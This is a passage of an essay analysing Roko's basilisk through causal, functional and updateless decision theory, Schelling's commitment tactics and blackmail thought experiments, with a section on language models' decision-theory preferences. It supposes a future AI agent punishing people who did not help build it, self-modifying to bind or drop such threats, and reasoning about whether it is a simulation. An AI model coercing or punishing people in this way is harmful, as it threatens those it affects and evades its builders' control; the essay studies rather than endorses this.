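The other party must also learn of the commitment in time. Schelling calls the tactic a needless loss of flexibility unless one can make it fully evident to the opponent. In his example of two people bargaining by letter, a commitment binds its author once signed, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. By then she may have signed a commitment of her own. Someone who cannot receive messages can have the advantage here, because no message can deter her from committing first.

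In this respect Ann is better placed than the agent, since anything it signs comes too late to influence her.

### An agent that can rewrite itself

A computer program that can rewrite its own code may be able to bind itself more thoroughly than a house buyer can. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), Soares and Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ask what a CDT agent with this ability would turn itself into.

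The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and its copy, in which each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Suppose the agent can rewrite itself just before someone copies it. If it makes itself cooperate with its copy, the copy inherits the change, and the agent gets 2 instead of 1. Because the change causes a better result, an agent that follows causal decision theory would choose to stop following it.

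Suppose the agent misses that chance and gets another chance to modify itself after the copying. The two programs will still choose alike, but neither causes the other's choice, so an agent that follows CDT will not modify itself, and both copies will defect.

Soares and Fallenstein conclude from this that whenever a CDT agent can rewrite itself, it will choose the best future conduct, judged only by what the rewriting would cause. It then does well in all problems like Newcomb's that begin after the rewriting, but still does badly in those that began before it.

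One might think this hardly matters, since the past is over. They answer with a case called Retro Blackmail:

1. A researcher obtains a copy of the original source code of a wealthy AI system. He can predict from it what the system will do.
2. The system learns of this and has an opportunity to rewrite itself.
3. The researcher decides whether to release a virus that would cost him and the system $150 million each. Only a payment of $100 million from the system would stop it. He releases the virus only if he is confident that the system will pay.

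The system would do best to rewrite itself so that it refuses at step 2. The researcher could tell from the original code that it would do this, so he would not release the virus. But a CDT system reasons that nothing it does now can change the copy the researcher already has. If he has predicted that it will refuse, it gains nothing by rewriting itself. If he has predicted that it will pay, he will release the virus anyway, and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. So the system stays willing to pay, the researcher foresees this, and the system loses $100 million.

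A system that was sure its modelled copy would decline the rewriting might even pay $49 million to avoid having to refuse, since refusing would cost it an extra $50 million. Offering the rewriting earlier, before the researcher obtained the code, would not help. He would still base his prediction on the original program, and according to CDT, changing the running program does not affect what a copy of the original would do.

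Soares and Fallenstein do not apply this to punishing people for their past choices, but one can extend their reasoning to Ann. Suppose that in its first moment the agent can rewrite itself so that it will punish everyone who held back. In the illustration, it would then get:

| | The agent binds itself to punish | The agent stays free and spares her |
|---|---|---|
| Ann helped | 100 | 100 |
| Ann did not help | 99 | 100 |

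By then the row is settled, and so is whatever Ann expected of the agent when she chose. Even if she had somehow used a perfect copy of its code to predict what it would do in its first moment, rewriting itself now would not change her prediction. The agent therefore gains nothing by binding itself if she helped, and loses 1 if she did not. The same is true for everyone else who chose before that moment, and for every later moment at which the agent might rewrite itself.

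A CDT agent therefore has no reason to commit itself to punishing people for choices they made before it existed, unless the commitment would influence someone who is still deciding. It may have a reason to commit itself to punishing people who later refuse to help it, if they can see the commitment. Soares and Fallenstein consider this indifference to problems that have already begun a defect in CDT, because it leaves the agent open to blackmail. Here, though, the agent would be making the threat, so its indifference protects Ann.

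### Builders who program the punishment in

The agent cannot commit itself before Ann decides, but the people trying to build it are already alive. They could tell her that they will program it to punish everyone who held back. This would be an ordinary threat by one group of people against another. Schelling describes a similar tactic, in which someone bargains through a representative whose instructions are hard or impossible to change, and lets the other side see this.

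But the machine does not yet exist when Ann decides whether to help, so the builders can only promise to write the instructions later. By the time they can install the punishment, she has already helped or not helped. If they value the agent's success as the agent itself does, installing the punishment gives them 99 and leaving it out gives them 100. They face the agent's problem slightly earlier and have no more reason than the agent to go through with the punishment, unless having had good reason to make a threat is itself a reason to carry it out, which philosophers dispute.

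The builders also cannot easily use the agent to gain a reputation for punishing. The chain store can fight in the first town while the other firms watch, but the builders cannot punish anyone with the agent until it exists, and by then they no longer need help to create it. If they planned a second agent, they might want to punish people to show the next donors that they keep their word. They could also hurt people earlier by ordinary means, but then the future agent would have no part in the threat.

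The builders might try to bind themselves with a bet like the house buyer's, agreeing to pay a third party a large sum if they leave the punishment out. Schelling points out that the seller of the house can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, since he will collect nothing if the sale goes through at $16,000. Ann could do the same, and she would give up anything less than 50 to escape the punishment. The builders would be glad to cancel as well. They could make canceling harder by betting with many people, because it might then cost too much to bring everyone together.

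Schelling also mentions a suggestion from debates about nuclear deterrence that a threat to retaliate may be more believable if the most resolute people hold the weapons. The builders could similarly have a fanatic program the punishment, but for Ann to find the threat believable, she would have to believe that he would still be in charge of the programming when the machine was ready.

The builders' best plan would be to write the punishment code before asking anyone for help and show it to people like Ann, so that the commitment came before her choice. The code would then have to survive all the later work on the machine. If it were only a rule attached to an agent that followed CDT and could rewrite itself, the agent would delete it, because the agent gets 100 without the rule and 99 with it. The builders would do better to give the agent a desire to punish strong enough that punishing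 is worth more than 1 to it, since it would then have a reason to keep the code. They would also have to make sure that they could not remove this desire themselves, because they would have every reason to do so once the donations had come in.

If they managed all this and Ann could check it, she would have a causal reason to help. She would face a believable threat from other people, and could respond in the usual ways, including by going to the police.

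She would probably not be the only target. Schelling imagines one man with a gun and six bullets holding up 20 people. They could overpower him if they were willing to lose six people and could agree on who would take the risk, so he might threaten to shoot any two who talk to each other. Builders who threatened the public would have less control, because they could not punish anyone until they had finished the machine. In the meantime, their targets could talk freely and try to stop the project.

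## How theories that choose whole policies could favour punishment

If an agent could bind itself to punish Ann before she chose, it might frighten her into helping, but it does not exist yet when she chooses. Under some decision theories, an agent should act as it would have wanted to bind itself to act, even if it never had the chance. If one of these theories is correct, an agent that learns Ann did not help might have a reason to punish her, although punishing her would leave it with 99 instead of 100.

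### Timeless, updateless and functional decision theory

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory starts from games like the prisoner's dilemma against a copy. It tells a player to compare what would happen if the reasoning she shares with her copy led them both to cooperate or both to defect, so she cooperates. According to LessWrong, two players can cooperate this way if both follow the theory and both know it. Soares and Fallenstein note that the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn arrived at the same idea independently.

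The cryptographer Wei Dai combined it with a second idea in updateless decision theory. Under Dai's theory, people choose the best policy as if they had not yet observed anything, then do whatever that policy prescribes for the situation they are in. Most people instead take in what they have observed and then look for the best act. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing between whole policies to the philosopher David Gauthier, who recommended it in 1994.

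Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares set out in 2017, draws on both ideas. They give a formula for it that differs from the formula for CDT in two places:

CDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*)

FDT: choose the *a* that maximises E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

E(*V*) is the expected value of the outcome, and *x* is what the person has observed. *P* stands for her beliefs and *G* for a diagram of what depends on what. The "do" means she changes one item in her picture of the world, works out what else would change with it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

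In the CDT formula, she changes only her physical act and its effects. In the FDT formula, she changes the conclusion her decision procedure reaches, so everything that depends on that conclusion changes too, including an accurate prediction someone made yesterday.

The formulas also use the observation *x* differently. CDT treats it as a settled fact. FDT uses it only to identify the relevant conclusion, which is what the procedure recommends to someone who sees *x*. FDT's calculation can therefore include outcomes in which the agent never sees *x*. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that compares whole policies, but they say this makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

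Much now depends on what counts as depending on a decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a predictor and the person she predicts to two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and add 6288 and 1048, both will show 7336, although neither affects the other. If both also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink.

Nobody has a general method for telling these cases apart. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add that we cannot yet say, even in principle, how a follower of FDT could learn what she needs to know. CDT is better off because people can discover what causes what by experiment.

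### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the effect of the different treatment of observations with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor is again right 99% of the time. She puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicts that the player will leave the $1,000 in box A behind on seeing both boxes full. The player sees that both boxes are full.

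Under both CDT and EDT, she should take both boxes. The million is plainly there, so taking both pays $1,001,000 and taking only one pays $1,000,000.

A follower of FDT asks what would happen if her decision procedure led her to take only box B when she saw both boxes full, and what would happen if it led her to take both. Let *q* be the probability that she would take both boxes if she saw box B empty.

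- If she would take one box, the predictor foresees this 99% of the time and fills box B. The other 1% of the time box B is empty, and she gets $1,000 with probability *q*. Her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*.
- If she would take both boxes, the predictor fills box B only by mistake. Her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*.

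The first is larger whatever *q* is, so she leaves $1,000 on the table while looking straight at the million.

Many people find this absurd. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it is the same choice as one most people find sensible. In a story by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver who is very good at detecting lies finds someone dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. Paying gains her nothing once she is safe. But if she would refuse to pay then, she cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver leaves her behind.

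The agent that finds that Ann did not help is worse off than either of these people, who have already received the benefit. A change to the boxes brings the problem closer to the agent's case. Suppose the predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the player would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing box B *empty*. A player with that policy finds box B full 99% of the time and can then take both boxes, so she expects 0.99 × $1,001,000 = $990,990. A player who would take the $1,000 expects only $11,000. FDT recommends the first policy, though one time in 100 its follower leaves the $1,000 behind and gets nothing. Punishing Ann would similarly leave the agent worse off after the benefit had failed to arrive, and the agent would do it because a policy of punishing made the benefit more likely.

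MacDermott and colleagues separate the two ideas behind FDT and work out what each combination recommends:

| Theory | Transparent boxes | Dilemma against a copy |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | Take both | Cooperate |
| CDT | Take both | Defect |
| FDT, altered to treat observations as settled | Take both | Cooperate |
| EDT, choosing policies | Take one | Cooperate |
| CDT, choosing policies | Take one | Defect |
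| FDT | Take one | Cooperate |

The agent has a reason to punish Ann only if it accepts both ideas. It has to disregard its knowledge that she did not help, much as the one-box player disregards seeing that the box is full. It also has to treat her expectation as depending on its policy, even though she formed it before the agent existed. Only FDT and policy-choosing EDT allow both.

CDT does not favour punishment even when the agent uses it to choose a whole policy, because nothing the agent physically does can have caused Ann's expectation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) mention a similar case in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, in which Newcomb's predictor works from the player's DNA at birth. CDT would then recommend taking both boxes even to a player who could choose her policy at any time after she was born.

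### Alice, who knows Bob's program

LessWrong's story of Alice and Bob is the most favourable case for the argument. Alice can read the program of Bob, a later agent, and is certain that he will one day exist. His program does things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she does not.

Bob could not blackmail Alice if he followed CDT, but if he follows timeless or updateless decision theory, he can recognise that she in effect has a copy of his program in her head. The copy reaches the same conclusion as he does about punishing her, and she bases her decision on that conclusion. Like a player facing a copy of himself, he therefore has a reason to be the sort of program that punishes, assuming that Alice does not refuse threats on principle.

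Unlike Alice, Ann has no program to read, because nobody has written it. She also can't be certain that the agent will ever exist, and her own choice affects whether it does.

### The agent's policies compared before it exists

Suppose first that Ann can tell what the agent's actual policy is, and helps if and only if it would punish her for not helping. In the illustration, we can compare the expected value of two policies before the agent exists. If its policy is to punish people who do not help, Ann helps, so the agent exists with probability 0.6 and has nobody to punish. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If its policy is to spare everyone, Ann does not help, so the agent exists with probability 0.5 and the expected value is 0.5 × 100 = 50.

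If Ann would never help, whatever the agent's policy, punishing her is a pure loss. The policy of punishing her is then worth 0.5 × 99 = 49.5, and the policy of sparing her is worth 50.

| | Punish people who do not help | Spare everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Ann responds to the agent's real policy | 60 | 50 |
| Ann never helps | 49.5 | 50 |

Let *r* be the probability that Ann responds to the real policy, and suppose that otherwise she never helps. The policy of punishing is worth 60*r* + 49.5(1 − *r*), or 49.5 + 10.5*r*. Sparing everyone is worth 50 in either case. Punishing is the better policy when 10.5*r* is more than 0.5, so when *r* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

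The threshold is low because, beforehand, Ann's help is worth 10 to the agent, while its expected loss from having to punish her is at most 0.5. If the agent would lose 10 by punishing her instead of 1, *r* would have to be above 1/3. A larger loss therefore raises the threshold, whereas any loss at all is enough to stop an agent that follows CDT and has nothing else to gain from punishing her.

The agent could lower the threshold further by punishing only some of the time. If Ann knew that it would punish her with probability 0.1, she would expect to lose 0.5 × 0.1 × 50 = 2.5 by holding back, which is still more than the 2 she loses by helping. The agent's expected loss from punishing an Ann who never helps would fall to 0.05, and *r* would only have to be above 1/201. But Ann would then have to know the agent well enough to distinguish a policy of punishing one person in ten from one of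 punishing nobody.

These sums depend on Ann's response to the agent's *real* policy. Suppose she has some fixed probability *h* of helping, which comes from her temperament or from something she read, and which would be the same whatever the agent was going to do. The two policies are then worth:

Punish: 60*h* + 49.5(1 − *h*)

Spare: 60*h* + 50(1 − *h*)

Sparing is better by 0.5(1 − *h*), so the policies are equally good only if *h* is 1, when Ann is certain to help and the agent never has anyone to punish. Sparing is still better if Ann is terrified and very likely to help, because her fear benefits the agent just as much when the agent plans to spare her.

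*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes the same two extremes for Newcomb's problem. At one extreme, the player's decision theory entirely determines the prediction, so followers of CDT find box B empty and followers of EDT find it full. At the other, the decision theory has no effect on the prediction, and a player who takes both boxes ends up $1,000 richer than one who takes only box B.

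### Can the agent treat its own existence as an open question?

The figures of 60 and 50 both include a chance that the agent never exists. But an agent reviewing the records of what Ann did knows that it exists. If it takes that as settled, her help is worth nothing to it in the illustration, since it has 100 either way. A policy of punishing would be worth 100 if she responded to it and 99 if she did not, while sparing her would be worth 100 in both cases. The case for punishing therefore depends on the agent reasoning as if its existence were still undecided.

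FDT already requires people to reason as if a box in front of them might be empty, so perhaps this is just a more extreme case of that. How natural this reasoning is may depend on what the agent wants. Roko's agent wants to save lives, and people would die in the possible histories in which nobody built it, so it has some reason to care how likely those histories were. An agent that cared only about its own experiences would have less reason to care, because it has no experiences in those histories. Critics of FDT object to judging a choice by possibilities that one knows did not happen.

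Roko's argument depends on this a little less than the illustration does, because donations would also have brought his agent into existence sooner. Suppose Ann's help would have given the agent an earlier start, worth a further 10 to it. If the agent took its existence as settled, but not Ann's choice, a policy of punishing would give it 110 if she responded and 99 if she did not. Sparing her would give it 100, so punishing has the higher expected value when *r* is above 1/11. The agent could accept that it exists, but it would still have to set aside what it knows about Ann's choice.

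### What Ann would have to know

Ann's model of the agent does not have to be perfect. Suppose she predicts its policy correctly with probability *p*, whichever policy it has, and helps whenever she expects punishment. The policy of punishing is then worth 60*p* + 49.5(1 − *p*), and sparing is worth 50*p* + 60(1 − *p*), since she sometimes helps an agent that would have spared her. Punishing is better as long as *p* is above about 51.2%. Soares and Fallenstein similarly think that if a machine's programmers could predict its choices correctly 90% of the time, that would be enough to give the machine a problem like Newcomb's.

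So Ann would only need to guess slightly better than a coin toss, but she would have to do so because her guess varies with the agent's actual policy. If she picked up the idea of a vengeful machine from an internet forum, she would have the same idea whichever machine people eventually built. Her expectation might still turn out to be right, but only by coincidence.

Yudkowsky named this as an obstacle in his 2014 Reddit comments. Under the theory he had proposed, players must know certain things about each other before they can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and he thought the same was true of blackmail. As far as he could tell, nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to set themselves up as a victim, even if they were trying to. He gave no proof, but it's hard to see where such knowledge would come from while nobody knows how the machine will work.

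One might reply that Ann doesn't need the program, because she and the agent could each work out whether punishing people like her is rational and reach the same answer. Yudkowsky and Soares allow for such links. They imagine humans and aliens who discover arithmetic independently and whose calculators agree, and they suggest that two species might arrive at the same decision theory in the same way. If the question about punishing has one correct answer, and both Ann and the agent can find it, then her expectation and the agent's policy would both depend on that answer.

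In practice the link would be weak. Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is correct, so Ann could easily settle on the wrong one, and the agent might not follow the correct one. Whether the agent would punish also depends on its aims and on what it would lose by punishing, which she can't learn from abstract reasoning. The people with the best chance of modelling the agent would be its designers, who are already helping to create it.

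### Being believed without punishing anyone

Yudkowsky's other obstacle is that the agent would have a reason to cheat. An agent that hoped to influence Ann would want her to believe that it punishes people, but it would most like to spare everyone while she believed this, and so save the resources that punishment would use. He compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player would most like to defect while the other cooperates, expecting cooperation in return.

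Suppose that in the illustration Ann's fear gives her a 0.9 chance of helping. An agent that punishes her if she doesn't help then gets 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 49.5 = 58.95. An agent that inspires the same fear but spares her anyway gets 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59. The difference is small, but the agent that spares her does better unless she is certain to help.

Cheating fails only if Ann can tell a sincere punisher from an agent that will relent at the last moment. She might know a good deal about the agent, including that it would like people to fear it, and still not know what it would do at step 4. Then her belief is the same for both kinds of agent, and sparing her is the better policy.

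Yudkowsky thought that two AI systems that knew each other in great detail and strongly wished to cooperate might be able to rule out cheating. Each would then gain from letting the other inspect it. But Ann has nothing to gain from understanding the agent that well, because doing so would only give it a reason to carry out its threat. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would make that effort, even if a human could.

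### Could the agent be a thought in Ann's mind?

A different argument is meant to give the agent a reason to punish without giving up CDT. If Ann predicts the agent by modelling it, the agent might wonder whether it is the real agent or the model. If it is the model, its decision affects what Ann does.

Philosophers have used this idea to defend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues describe a player who thinks there is a 50% chance that she is a simulation the predictor is running. If she is, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box B. If she is not, taking one box costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more to her than taking both, so CDT recommends it. FDT also recommends taking one box, but its follower treats her decision as settling both the prediction and the real choice, whereas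 this player thinks she is settling only one of them and doesn't know which.

In the illustration, suppose it appears to the agent that Ann did not help, and the agent gives probability *m* to being a model that she is consulting before deciding whether to help. If it is the model, deciding to punish leads her to help, which is worth 10 to the real agent. If it is the real agent, punishing her leaves it worse off by 1. CDT then recommends punishing when 10*m* is more than 1 − *m*, which is true when *m* is above 1/11.

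This agrees with the threshold of 1/21 for *r*. Suppose Ann consults an accurate model one time in 21 and otherwise never helps, and that the agent's policy is to punish. The expected number of models is 1/21, and the expected number of real agents facing an Ann who did not help is 20/21 × 0.5 = 10/21, so one in 11 of the combined total is a model. Cooper and colleagues cite a proof by Piccione and Rubinstein that this kind of agreement is general. When every prediction is made by running exact copies, CDT can recommend the policy that looks best in advance, provided people judge how likely they are to be a copy by counting copies. Not everyone accepts this way of counting. Cooper and colleagues show that, for a predictor who is right 75% of the time, counting copies gives a player a 1/3 chance of being simulated, while a rival method gives 1/4.

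The obvious reply is that a superintelligent machine could find out whether it was a thought in a human head by multiplying two 100-digit numbers and checking the answer. Ann can imagine the machine passing that test, but she cannot produce the digits of the answer.

Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps an agent could get round this by identifying with anything that is certain to act exactly as it does, even if that thing is not a detailed simulation. Ann's thought would then have to reach the same decision about punishing as the agent, but would not have to be capable of long multiplication. This still requires the thought to be accurate, though, and a vague picture of an angry machine gives the agent no reason to suppose that the picture's decision will match its own.

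The argument also assumes that the model would care what happened to the real agent. A model that wanted only to go on existing in Ann's mind would gain nothing from making her help.

A further, more technical gap is that the methods Cooper and colleagues develop work only if the predictor's behaviour changes smoothly as the player becomes more likely to choose one option. They show that in some cases with sudden jumps, no reasonable view about who one might be will always bring CDT into line with the best policy. Ann's behaviour would jump in this way if she knew the agent's exact chance of punishing her. She would hold back if it was below 8% and help if it was higher.

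### Which decision theory do language models favour?

Whether a real machine would follow any of these theories is partly an empirical question, and researchers have begun testing language models. Caspar Oesterheld and others released a benchmark in 2024 which, according to Epoch AI, contains 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about a model's attitudes. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports their finding that more capable models were more likely to take one box, and mentions a test from June 2025 in which every model did. In the article's own informal test in early 2026, all seven models took one box, though two switched to both when the prize in box B fell from $1,000,000 to $1,001. The switch is not necessarily a mistake, because EDT and FDT also recommend both boxes at that prize if the predictor is right 99% of the time. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after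 RL* found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred FDT in 100 out of 100 answers. In the same experiment, Kimi K2.6 became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT correct after it was trained on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself, with each answer scored against the others in its group. A model may also endorse one theory and act on another. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that models typically defect when they actually play a prisoner's dilemma, although signs that the other player resembles them can lead them to cooperate.

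## How a policy of refusing can remove the reason to threaten

A policy of punishing people who did not help is worth having only if it leads some people to help. Ann can therefore influence whether the agent has any reason to threaten her. Decision theorists have studied this kind of influence in problems where a blackmailer targets only people he predicts will pay.

### Counterfactual Blackmail

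Soares and Fallenstein describe a simpler relative of Retro Blackmail, in which the system has no chance to rewrite itself after its code is stolen. As before, the researcher's virus would cost him and the system at least $150 million each if he released it, and the system could stop it only by paying $100 million. He can predict the system perfectly from its code, and he releases the virus only if he is quite sure that the system will pay.

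Suppose the system follows CDT. We can work backwards from its last decision:

1. If the virus is out, the system loses $100 million by paying and at least $150 million by refusing. It cannot undo the release, so it pays.
2. The researcher can see this in the code. He expects to gain $100 million by releasing the virus and nothing by keeping it to himself.
3. He releases the virus, and the system loses $100 million.

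Now suppose the system has a policy of refusing. The researcher sees that releasing the virus would lose him $150 million and gain him nothing, so he does not release it, and the system loses nothing. Refusing would cost the system an extra $50 million only if the virus were released.

A system that follows CDT pays because it treats the release as settled before it considers paying. Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT would still recommend *building* a system that refuses. A system that chooses whole policies refuses without needing to commit in advance.

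The system can remove the researcher's reason to threaten it without refusing every time. If he cared only about his average result, he would break even at a 60% chance of payment, because 0.6 × 100 = 0.4 × 150. He would therefore lose on average by threatening a system that paid half the time. Yudkowsky suggests something similar for the ultimatum game, in a comment that LessWrong quotes. Two people can share $10 but get nothing unless they agree on the split. If the other player insists on $6 and Yudkowsky thinks $5 is fair, Yudkowsky agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so insisting on $6 is no better than accepting an even split.

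### Mechanical Blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares use a version with smaller sums. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that would publish it on the internet, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. She predicts him perfectly, and runs the program only if she predicts that he will pay. The program then sends him a letter explaining his position.

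Under CDT, a victim who gets the letter should pay, because $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. EDT gives the same advice, since the program is already running and paying is much better news than refusing. A follower of FDT instead compares what would happen if his decision procedure led him to pay on getting the letter with what would happen if it led him to refuse:

| Response to the letter | Chance of getting it | Loss if it comes | Expected loss |
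|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 100% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Refuse | 0% | $1,000,000 | $0 |

He refuses, and because the blackmailer foresees this, she never sends the letter.

The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so running the program is worthwhile only if the chance of payment is above 99.9%. Even a slight reputation for refusing to pay would make someone a bad target.

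### A blackmailer who makes mistakes

Real blackmailers are not perfect predictors. Suppose this one recognises everybody who would pay, but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. Then:

Expected loss from a policy of paying = $1,000

Expected loss from a policy of refusing = *e* × $1,000,000

Refusing is the better policy as long as *e* is below 0.1%. Yudkowsky and Soares use an error rate of 0.09%, at which refusing costs $900 on average. They conclude that a follower of FDT would refuse even after receiving the letter, knowing that the blackmailer had made a mistake about him and that he was about to lose $1,000,000. Philosophers dispute whether refusing then could be rational.

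They add that he would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. But by their own figures, refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so they probably meant 0.11%, at which it would cost $1,100. If the blackmailer also overlooks payers at the same rate *e*, a policy of paying costs slightly less than $1,000, and the threshold falls only from 0.1% to about 0.0999%.

For other sums, refusing is the better policy when *e* is below the demand divided by the harm. In Counterfactual Blackmail, that threshold is 100/150, or about 67%. Even if the researcher mistook 60% of refusers for payers, refusing would cost the system $90 million on average, against $100 million for paying. Refusing is hardest to justify when the demand is small and the threatened harm is enormous, as in most retellings of the basilisk.

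In the illustration, refusing is the better policy for Ann if there is less than an 8% chance that an existing agent would punish someone who refuses threats. This is the same threshold as when she weighed the odds of punishment. But an agent that punishes only when being feared benefits it would be less likely to punish someone who refuses threats than to punish someone who might have given in, so the chance she has to consider may now be smaller.

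A high error rate is also bad for the blackmailer. At 0.11%, she gains $1,000 from each payer and loses an average of $1,100 on each refuser. If half the people she considers are refusers, she would do better to give up blackmail. A victim who knew this might want everyone to refuse, but his own refusal would still cost him $1,100 on average, unless other people's decisions matched his.

### Ann's two grounds for disregarding the threat

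In both blackmail problems, a device does the harm. Once the researcher has released the virus or the blackmailer has started the program, neither has anything left to decide, so the victim can't hope they will change their minds. His only protection is that they could foresee his refusal before acting.

The agent has no such device. It must choose whether to give up 1 to punish Ann after it finds that she did not help. Ann therefore has two separate reasons to disregard the threat. First, an agent that follows CDT, with no reputation to build and no taste for revenge, would have no motive to punish her, however timid she was. Second, her own refusal can protect her even from an agent that chooses whole policies. If such an agent could tell that she would never give in, it would expect 49.5 from a policy of punishing her and 50 from sparing her, so it would spare her.

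But Ann's refusal would have to be firmer than a blackmail victim's. The table shows how likely the target must be to give in before each threat is worth making. In the agent's case, that likelihood is the chance that Ann responds to its real policy, and the amounts are expected values from before the agent exists.

| Who threatens | Gain if the target gives in | Loss if the target refuses | Chance of giving in needed |
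|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher | $100 million | $150 million | 60% |
| The mechanical blackmailer | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 99.9% |
| The agent (illustration) | 10 | 0.5 | 4.8% |

The researcher would have no reason to threaten a system with a 20% chance of paying, but the agent would still have reason to threaten Ann if she had the same chance of giving in, because punishing her would use so few of its resources compared with what her help would be worth. Some threateners might not respond to refusal at all.

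### Yudkowsky's rule for trades and threats

Yudkowsky recommended refusal in his first reply to Roko in 2010, before he deleted Roko's post. The comment, which LessWrong reproduces, describes an "obvious equilibrium" of taking part in all beneficial acausal trades and ignoring all acausal blackmail. In an acausal trade, two sides never communicate, but each does something for the other because it predicts that the other will do its part. Two copies of an agent who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma make such a trade.

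A theory can allow such trades without leaving people open to such threats. The two are related, since an agent that can bind itself to keep a promise when it no longer benefits from doing so can also bind itself to carry out a costly threat. But the person on the receiving end can treat promises and threats differently. According to LessWrong, a reputation for sticking to agreements attracts trading partners, and a reputation for never giving in deters blackmailers. One person can have both reputations, just as plenty of companies pay their suppliers on time but would not pay a ransom.

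Yudkowsky also told Roko, in capital letters, not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences considering whether to blackmail him. He believed only such detailed thought could give them a motive to follow through.

Someone who has never modelled the agent in detail cannot respond to its real policy, so the agent gains nothing by actually being the kind that punishes, however frightened she is. This defence is different from refusing, which a person can do while fully understanding the threat.

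Ignorance is probably a more dependable defence for Ann than refusing, because it needs no resolve and she already has it. But it would stop protecting her if she could read a real agent's program, as Alice can read Bob's. She would then have to rely on refusing.

Yudkowsky proposed leaving any worthwhile acausal trades to a friendly AI, a superintelligent system that people could trust to pursue good ends. He thought such a system would probably also cancel the effects of any real blackmail, so nobody would have a motive to attempt it.

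### Telling threats from trades

To follow Yudkowsky's rule, one has to tell a threat from a trade, which can be hard. Suppose the researcher's virus is already out. If the system pays, it loses $100 million instead of $150 million, and the researcher gains $100 million instead of losing $150 million. Both do better than they would without the payment, as in a trade. The payment looks like giving in only when we compare it with what would have happened if the researcher had left the system alone.

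A follower of the rule therefore needs to know how the other side would have behaved if it had never expected to gain from her response. This is easy in the illustration, because an agent that could not influence Ann would have spared her. In ordinary bargaining, where each side can make the other worse off by walking away, people often disagree about what counts as being left alone.

A problem called XOR Blackmail contains no threat at all, despite its name. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, describe a woman who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: either there are no termites and she will pay when she gets the letter, or there are termites and she will not pay. ("XOR"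 is a logician's term for "exactly one of the two".)

Under EDT she should pay, because paying after getting the letter is proof that the house has no termites. Under CDT and FDT she should refuse, because her choice doesn't affect whether the termites are there, and a policy of paying would change only the cases in which the letter comes. EDT is wrong here because it recommends paying for good news. The predictor never threatens to harm her, and refusing is sensible even if it deters no one.

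### Does a rational target always refuse?

Yudkowsky offered his rule as a stopgap until someone had a better version of timeless decision theory and could "prove that formally". Nobody has published such a proof, and there are reasons to doubt that one would cover every threat. For example, FDT recommends paying the mechanical blackmailer when the error rate is 0.11%. FDT recommends the policy with the best expected result, which is often but not always to refuse.

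Yudkowsky himself presented a model at a workshop in which the victim gives in. *The Blackmail Equation*, a write-up of it, describes a baron who has had an affair with a countess. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100. If she pays him to keep quiet, she loses 10 and he gains 10. Each can read the other's decision procedure, as if they were two computer programs. The baron goes through four tactics:

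- keep quiet whatever she does;
- reveal the affair whatever she does;
- reveal it only if she pays;
- reveal it only if she does not pay.

He works out how she would respond to each of his possible tactics if she knew about it. She treats his tactic as fixed and chooses her best reply, so she pays only if he would otherwise reveal the affair. Blackmail therefore brings him 10, and no other tactic brings him more than 0.

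How much the baron would suffer from carrying out his threat makes no difference. He could also threaten to burn down his own palace, because he expects her to pay and never expects to have to do it. The countess calculates correctly. She gives in because she treats his tactic as settled, although he chose it only because he could see that she would give in.

One reader asked why the countess couldn't have committed herself never to respond to blackmail. If she had, and the baron knew it, he would have lost 100 by threatening her, so he wouldn't have done it. The model doesn't allow for this, because it lets the baron choose a response to each thing she might do, while the countess can only pay or not pay. Being able to read each other's programs does not by itself protect her, because the outcome depends on which of them treats the other's decision as fixed.

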